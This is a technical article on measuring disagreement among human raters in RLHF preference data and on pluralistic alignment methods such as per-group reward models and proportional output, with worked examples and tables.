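| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable raters make the problem worse, because a rater who always picks the better response does not show how much better it is.

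An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. Without using scores, it trains a language model to write responses that people would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. In a majority cycle, the model varies its responses, which Liu, Long and colleagues see as a way to preserve minority views. But when there is no penalty and one response beats all the others, the model always chooses that response. For the ten raters, that would be X, which four of them rank last.

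The worst result is for RLHF with the penalty, where distortion can grow exponentially with β. It rests on an extreme example. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone values response C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. On average, A is worth about 500 times as much as B. C almost always beats both, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because of that one person. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model therefore scores B above A. If the starting model also almost never writes C, and the penalty stops it from learning to, only A and B are left and the trained model writes B. For this to happen, C must appear in the training comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as A or B, even though the language model hardly ever writes it.

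Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They analyze a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and find that in a typical case distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. Making that ratio ten times bigger adds only 2.3 to B. With no mismatch, distortion is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. They conclude in the paper's summary that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have diverse preferences.

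This is a strong reply to the exponential result, and suggests that developers should mostly collect comparisons of responses their own model is likely to write. That conflicts with the earlier advice to include deliberately varied responses, which reveal more disagreement but increase the mismatch. The unavoidable loss also remains, and a minority can still be badly served when the average is good.

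Worst cases may also be far from typical ones. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then used other ratings to measure the loss directly. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their own method, which uses each person's group memberships and can treat groups differently. They also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favorite response, as long as the penalty allows the model to give it. Opinions about coffee may not resemble opinions about politics, but ratings like these would be just as easy to collect for model responses.

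### One reward model, case by case

High A and high P don't occur together, because P can't exceed 1 − A unless there is a majority cycle. The table describes a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair.

| Raters' rankings | A | P | What a single reward model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone agrees | High | Low | Follows the shared order, if its parameters allow it |
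| 90% hold one ranking, 10% the reverse | 0.8 | 0.2 | Matches 90% of judgments but gets every one of the minority's wrong |
| Six rank X, Y, Z and four rank Y, Z, X | 0.47 | 0.53 | Puts the compromise Y above the majority's favorite X |
| Two opposed halves | 0 | 1 | Gives all responses equal scores, although a second model could satisfy everyone |
| A wide spread of tastes, or careless raters | Low | Near the chance baseline | Gives nearly equal scores, and a second model helps much less |
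| Condorcet's cycle | 0.33 | 0.44 | Gives equal scores; in a less symmetrical cycle, overrides at least one majority |

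## What else can be measured, and what should be done with the result?

Several other measures of disagreement can be used instead of A and P. Most need less data than P, but most also give the same value whether raters are split into two opposed camps or hold a wide spread of opinions.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives the formula

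kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Fleiss's kappa extends this to larger panels. Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead, and equals 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses alpha because it can handle any number of raters, items and answer options.

For comparisons, these measures add little to the ones already described. If developers show each pair of responses in random order, raters who choose at random agree half the time. Kappa is then twice the observed agreement minus 1, which equals the average pairwise tau. It is −0.2 for both of the earlier groups of six raters, the one split into two opposed halves and the one in which each rater gave a different order.

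Correcting for chance matters more for thumbs-up data, where the correction can be severe. Suppose two raters agree on 85% of responses. If each approves half of them, kappa is 0.7. If each approves 90%, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa falls to 0.17. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) lists this sensitivity to lopsided labels among the common criticisms of such measures, along with their failure to account for systematic differences between groups of raters.

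### Kendall's W

Kendall's W, or coefficient of concordance, measures how far a whole panel agrees on a ranking. Add up the ranks that each response received, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. With n raters and m responses,

W = 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

W is 1 if all raters give the same ranking and 0 if all the rank totals are equal. It depends only on the totals, so it measures how far apart the Borda scores are. It is 0 for Condorcet's cycle, although A is 1/3. If a share q of the raters gives the exact reverse of the ranking everyone else gives, W = (1 − 2q)², which is still 0.64 when q is 10%.

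Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, checked W before merging rankings. They wanted an AI judge that could score automatically written reports, each pairing a chart with an interpretation. Four people with data science experience compared sets of five reports, and the researchers merged their preferences into a consensus ranking for the AI judges to match. They wanted W to be "sufficiently high", and it ranged from 0.51 to 0.65 across six sets.

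These six values are less reassuring than they look, because four people ranking at random average a W of 0.25. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) gives the usual significance test, which compares n(m − 1)W with a chi-square distribution. With four raters (n) and five reports (m), W must reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, and two of the values, 0.51 and 0.54, fall short. The test is only approximate for so few raters.

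The same paper gives a correction for ties, which subtracts n × Σ(t³ − t) from the denominator, where t is the size of each tied group. The corrected W is 0.59 for the 14 people who ranked responses to the beef question. That is far higher than random rankings would be expected to produce, but it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement comes from a camp of like-minded raters.

W can also measure agreement when raters have no comparisons in common. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) had five people each make 170 choices between short texts written to counter a claim, and no two people judged the same pair. The researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, ranked the roughly 90 texts that all five had seen, and computed W from those rankings. W was significantly above chance in eight of nine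 conditions, with chance estimated by shuffling each person's ranking 500 times. A developer could also compute P from such rankings, but each person had seen each text only two or three times, so many apparent disagreements would be noise.

### How much variation the responses explain

*Distributional Preference Learning* takes a different approach. It trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, then asks how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between responses:

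r² = (variance of the average scores) / (variance of the average scores + average variance within a response).

The rest, 1 − r², is the share due to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the choices but isn't in the model's input, such as who the rater was. The method needs only anonymous comparisons.

The researchers tested this measure, r², on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. When they trained the model on only one half, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. When they combined the halves without indicating which criterion the raters had used, r² fell to 0.53. The measure therefore detected a hidden cause that the researchers knew was there. A second version of the model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three cases, so values from different versions aren't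 comparable.

A low r² doesn't show whether the raters are divided into camps. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that the method averages over the hidden context separately in each situation, which discards the information about which judgments come from the same person. Both groups of six raters split evenly on every pair, so all the average scores are equal and r² is zero for both groups.

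### Distance from a single peak

Some measures look for two peaks in the scores that a response receives. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use normalized distance from unimodality. To compute it, find the most common score and move away from it in both directions. The number of raters should keep falling. If it rises anywhere, take the largest rise from one score to the next:

distance from unimodality = (largest rise) / (share of raters who gave the most common score).

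This handles the example where entropy failed. The value is 1 if half the raters score a response 1 and half score it 5, and 0 if the ratings are spread evenly over 3, 4 and 5 or over all five scores.

The measure also works on the ranks that each response receives. Here it is for the two groups of six raters, next to Kendall's W:

| Measure | Two opposed halves | One rater per order |
|---|---|---|
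| Kendall's W | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from unimodality, X | 1 | 0 |
| Distance from unimodality, Y | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from unimodality, Z | 1 | 0 |

In the group with opposed halves, three raters rank X first, three rank it last, and none rank it in the middle. In the other group, each response gets each rank twice, so there is no second peak. W is the same for both groups, but their distance from unimodality differs.

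It still treats each response separately, so it can't show whether the same people dislike X on one prompt and a similar response on the next. It is also unreliable for small panels. If five raters give scores of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5, the value is 0.33 because of a single rater. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) warns that tests for two peaks are unstable with around five raters per item. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found little improvement beyond 20 raters, but their only data with many more raters per item came from the DICES safety datasets, where most items show no polarization.

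### Agreement within and between known groups

If a developer knows something about the raters, such as their age or country, they can measure whether people agree more within a group than across groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues divide the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means membership makes no difference, and a higher ratio means members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, they shuffle the raters' demographic details many times, keeping each person's answers together, and count how often a random group gets a ratio as extreme as the real one.

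The ratio is misleading when groups are directly opposed. If the two halves of the six-rater group are men and women, the average tau is 1 within each half and −1 between them. The ratio is then −1, which by the paper's interpretation would mean that people agree more with outsiders than with their own group. Reporting the two agreement figures separately avoids the problem.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compare the polarization within a real group with the average polarization within random groups of the same size. Their formula gives a positive value when the real group is more divided internally than the random ones. But they write that a positive value means the group disagrees with outsiders, and that internal division makes the value negative. Either the formula or the explanation must be wrong, so the signs of their published results are hard to interpret.

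Neither method detects camps that the developer hasn't thought to look for. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite an earlier study in which safety ratings hardly differed by race or gender alone but did differ between combinations of the two. Unlike these methods, P detects camps without data on who belongs to them.

| Measure | Data needed | Does it separate camps from a spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Vote shares on each pair | No |
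| P | Each rater's ranking | Often, if compared with a baseline |
| Kappa and alpha | Several labels per item | No |
| Kendall's W | Rank totals | No |
| r² | Anonymous comparisons | No |
| Distance from unimodality | Many scores or ranks per response | Yes, but for one response at a time |
| Within and between groups | Labels, and each rater's group | Only if the camps match known groups |

### A measurement procedure

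No existing dataset has everything needed to use these measures well, but a modest study could collect it. Suppose 40 people each rank four responses to each of the same 100 prompts, which makes 4,000 rankings. Forty raters would probably include at least two members of a camp that makes up 10% of the population, and using the same prompts for everyone would make it possible to check whether camps persist from prompt to prompt. At three minutes per ranking, each person would work for five hours, spread over several sessions.

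The responses must differ enough for people to disagree about them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a model write three deliberately diverse responses to each opening prompt in Community Alignment and added one ordinary response. This mixture seems sensible because it shows how raters judge the model's usual output alongside the alternatives. Raters should also mark which responses they find acceptable.

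Each person should rank about five of the prompts again a few days later, with the responses in a different order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though the gap could be chance in such a small sample. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were, and the repeats showed the two responses in reverse order. Raters gave exactly the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases. That study also included pairs of identical responses, which are a simple way to identify raters who aren't paying attention.

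The analysis starts with A and average pairwise tau for each prompt. Forty raters who toss coins would have an average A of about 0.13, so a value near that means no majority view is visible. The next calculations are P, the sizes of the two camps and the distance between their rankings. P is then compared with panels simulated from a single consensus, as described earlier. Reward models are too poor at flagging disputes to replace this step.

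A high P on individual prompts could still come from a different division of raters each time. A team can test this by using half the prompts to divide the raters into two camps, giving each camp its own ranking on each prompt and choosing the division that lowers total swap distance the most. It then keeps the camps fixed and finds each camp's best ranking on each of the remaining prompts. The drop in total distance compared with one ranking for everybody measures how useful the camps are on new prompts. Random camps would also lower the distance a little, so the team can compare this drop with the drop after shuffling the camp labels.

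The earlier 20 raters split ten against ten on each of two prompts, and they can be grouped into two camps by their answers to the first. If the same people are on each side of the second prompt, no disagreement on it remains within either camp, but if each camp splits evenly on the second prompt, the grouping doesn't reduce the disagreement.

Researchers should not merge raw scores across comments before looking for camps. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos describe two comments, one that only men call toxic and one that only women do. If the scores for both comments are pooled, men and women have the same distribution, which hides the conflict. The test above avoids this by giving each camp a new ranking on every prompt.

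Finally, someone has to read the responses that divide the camps, which can be identified from the central rankings. The raters' own reasons can help explain why the camps disagree, and Community Alignment includes a written explanation for 44% of its comparisons. A developer who has a list of camp members can also test whether the camps correspond to age, country or another known characteristic.

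### Matching the remedy to the result

| Result | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A is high, and P is near its baseline | Pool the judgments |
| People change their own answers | Improve the question, or collect more labels |
| Camps read the prompt or the instructions differently | Clarify them and ask again |
| Stable camps persist across prompts | Train a reward model for each camp, or give each camp a share of the outputs |
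| Stable tastes spread over a wide range | Personalize, or keep a distribution of scores |
| Most people accept several responses | Keep all the acceptable responses |

These categories can overlap, and different prompts in one dataset may need different treatment. Pooling is also reasonable when P is above its baseline but a second model would add little.

Developers should clarify the question they ask raters before trying anything more elaborate, because doing so takes little effort and can remove an apparent split between raters. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five people judged whether 30 outputs had stayed within the scope of the task. One marked a single output as below target, while another marked 13. The researchers traced the disagreement mainly to how people read the rubric. Training separate reward models on those labels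 would have built that misunderstanding into the models. If the user's prompt is the unclear part, the developer could instead add a response that asks what the user means.

### Several reward models

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) study two ways to train more than one reward model. The first gives each rater their own model, but the models share most of their structure. A shared network turns each response into k numbers, which might capture things like length or warmth, and each rater has k weights for how much each number matters to them. The reward is the weighted sum of the numbers. Adding a new rater requires only a new set of weights, because the network already exists.

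How much data this takes depends on the two parts of their error bound. One part shrinks as the total number of comparisons from all raters grows. The other is roughly proportional to k divided by the number of comparisons per rater, so adding more raters doesn't reduce it. The median rater made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM, which is enough to estimate a few personal weights but not hundreds. The guarantee also requires raters whose tastes differ in enough ways to reveal all k dimensions.

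Their other approach trains one reward model per cluster of raters. Using fewer clusters gives each model more data but makes it fit its members less closely. P and the later terms of the k-Kemeny sequence can help choose the number of clusters. If κ2 is far below κ1 but κ3 is only slightly below κ2, two models capture most of the benefit. If the sequence falls slowly, as it does for the six different orders, personal weights make more sense than clusters.

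### Giving each group its share

When a developer has to release one model for everybody, the model could produce different responses in proportion to their support, instead of always producing the one with the highest score. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim for a model that produces each response about as often as people rank it first.

Vote shares on pairs don't determine how many raters rank a response first. Half the raters put X first in the group split into two opposed halves, but only a third do in the group with six different orders, although both groups have the same vote shares. The researchers therefore use an upper limit, u, which is a response's lowest vote share against any other response. The share of raters who rank it first can't exceed u, because those raters prefer it in every comparison. The model then writes each response with a probability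 proportional to its u.

For the ten raters who split six to four between the rankings X > Y > Z and Y > Z > X, u is 0.6 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0 for Z. The model writes X 60% of the time and Y 40%, which matches the raters' first choices. In the earlier example, ordinary RLHF wrote Y about 96% of the time. The method works less well for the opposed halves, where u is 0.5 for all three responses, so the model writes each a third of the time, including Y, which nobody ranks first.

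The researchers prove that proportional output conflicts with majority rule, because no method can both guarantee each group some part of its share and always choose a response that beats every other one. They add a setting, β, that shifts the output toward responses with a higher u. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary RLHF's choice beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but it never chose the films that other people ranked first. With β at 0, the win rate fell to 60%, but each film's share of the output was at least 49% of its share of first choices.

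The results for language models are weaker. When GPT-4.1 simulated preferences about writing style, the lowest ratio of a group's output to its share rose from 0.38 with direct preference optimization to 0.50, and the win rate barely changed. For preferences about level of expertise, the ratio rose only from 0.13 to 0.14.

A developer who has followed the procedure above can count first choices directly and doesn't need the upper limit. But a proportional model gives every user the same mix of responses. If two halves of the population want opposite responses, alternating between them disappoints each person half the time. This is fairer than always giving the response one half prefers, but it satisfies no more people on average. Separate models would do better if users could choose between them.

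### Using Kendall's tau as the reward

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) use Kendall's tau as a training target instead of a diagnostic in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. Their federated setup treats each country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys as a group that keeps its data private and returns only a reward to a central server. A small language model, Gemma-2B-it, ranks four possible answers to a survey question, and a predictor for each country estimates how people there would rank them. The country's reward is the tau between the two rankings.

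The server then combines the rewards, giving more weight to countries that the model has served badly in the past. This is gentler than MaxMin-RLHF, which concentrates on whichever group is worst off. The researchers measure fairness as the average over questions of

1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the groups' scores / their mean)²),

which is 1 when all groups have the same score.

| | Supervised baseline | Tau reward, adaptive weights |
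|---|---|---|
| Fairness index | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Average tau | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Tau for the worst-served group | 0.25 | 0.47 |

When the model was rewarded for putting answers in exactly the right places, with more credit for higher places, the fairness index reached 0.95 by that measure.

The rise in tau for the worst-served group is more impressive than the change in fairness. A fairness index of 0.89 corresponds to scores that vary by about 35% of their mean, and 0.92 to about 29%. The index also doesn't measure how good the scores are, so it would be 1 if every country had a tau of 0.1. Part of the improvement over the baseline may come from reinforcement learning itself, since the baseline used only supervised training.

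Knowing A would help interpret the average tau of 0.58, because a single ranking's average tau with many groups can't exceed A. If the countries' rankings had an A of 0.6, the model would already be almost as good as a single ranking can be, and more training would achieve little. If their A were 0.9, most of the gap between 0.58 and 1 would be the model's error.

The study also shows how combining people's answers before measuring disagreement can hide divisions within a country. Each country has one ranking, based on how many people chose each answer. A country split 51 to 49 over its two most popular answers can have the same ranking as one split 90 to 10. Tau therefore measures agreement between countries but doesn't detect opposing groups within them. The researchers acknowledge that these surveys may be an easy case and suggest testing the method where preferences conflict more.

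### Keeping more than one answer

Developers often don't need to choose a single best response. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort short, single-turn English requests from real users by whether they allow several valid answers. Of the roughly 35,000 requests they kept, about 75% allowed several, and creative writing was the largest category among these. For such requests, a developer could give the same reward to every response that most raters accept, so that training doesn't push the model toward a response that raters only slightly prefer.

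A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores preserves more information, but developers still have to decide how to use it. *Distributional Preference Learning* tested a cautious rule that lowers a response's score if its distribution is wide. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF preferred the harmful answer on 25% of these prompts. The best cautious version preferred it on 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

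The rule makes sense for safety, where a response that some people consider dangerous deserves suspicion, but in matters of taste it could do harm by making outputs blander. A poem that half the raters love and half dislike would lose to one that everybody finds passable.

### No tested thresholds

Nobody appears to have tested how low A or how high P has to be before pooling makes the trained model worse. A fixed threshold for either index would also be hard to defend, because the chance baseline varies from panel to panel and the same P can describe very different groups.

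Some decisions don't need a threshold. On the rated responses, one reward model can match at most (1 + A)/2 of the judgments, and a second could add at most P/2. A developer can weigh that possible gain against the cost of another model, but can't tell from these limits how well a reward model will score new responses or whether users will prefer the language model trained on it.

To test whether P is a useful guide, researchers could sort prompts by P, train one reward model and then two on the same data, and compare the accuracy of the two setups on new judgments by the same people. If it is, the second model should improve accuracy most on prompts with a high P. Researchers would then need to train language models with both setups and ask members of each camp which they prefer. Without such evidence, the indices can justify a closer look at the data but not an automatic rule.

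### Whose disagreement counts?

Better validation wouldn't settle which disagreements deserve weight. P counts every rater equally, and A counts every pair of responses equally. The numbers can be the same whether a camp of raters prefers an outdated medical dose or a different tone. Developers should usually correct a preference for the outdated dose, but they might accommodate a preference for a different tone.

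Giving each group its share of the output may not be neutral, because the shares depend on which raters the developer recruited, and those raters may not resemble the model's users. Raters who know how the developer will use the results also have a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues propose charging raters according to how their answers affect the outcome, so that honesty is their best strategy, but this works only if the researchers' model of what raters want is right.

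Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos give an example of when a small minority deserves extra attention. A post may contain a coded insult that only members of the targeted group recognize. If these members make up 5% of the raters, A will be high, P will be low, and the majority will label the post harmless. Recruiting more people from that group would lower A and raise P without changing what the post means. The developer would still have to judge whether the minority noticed something the others missed.
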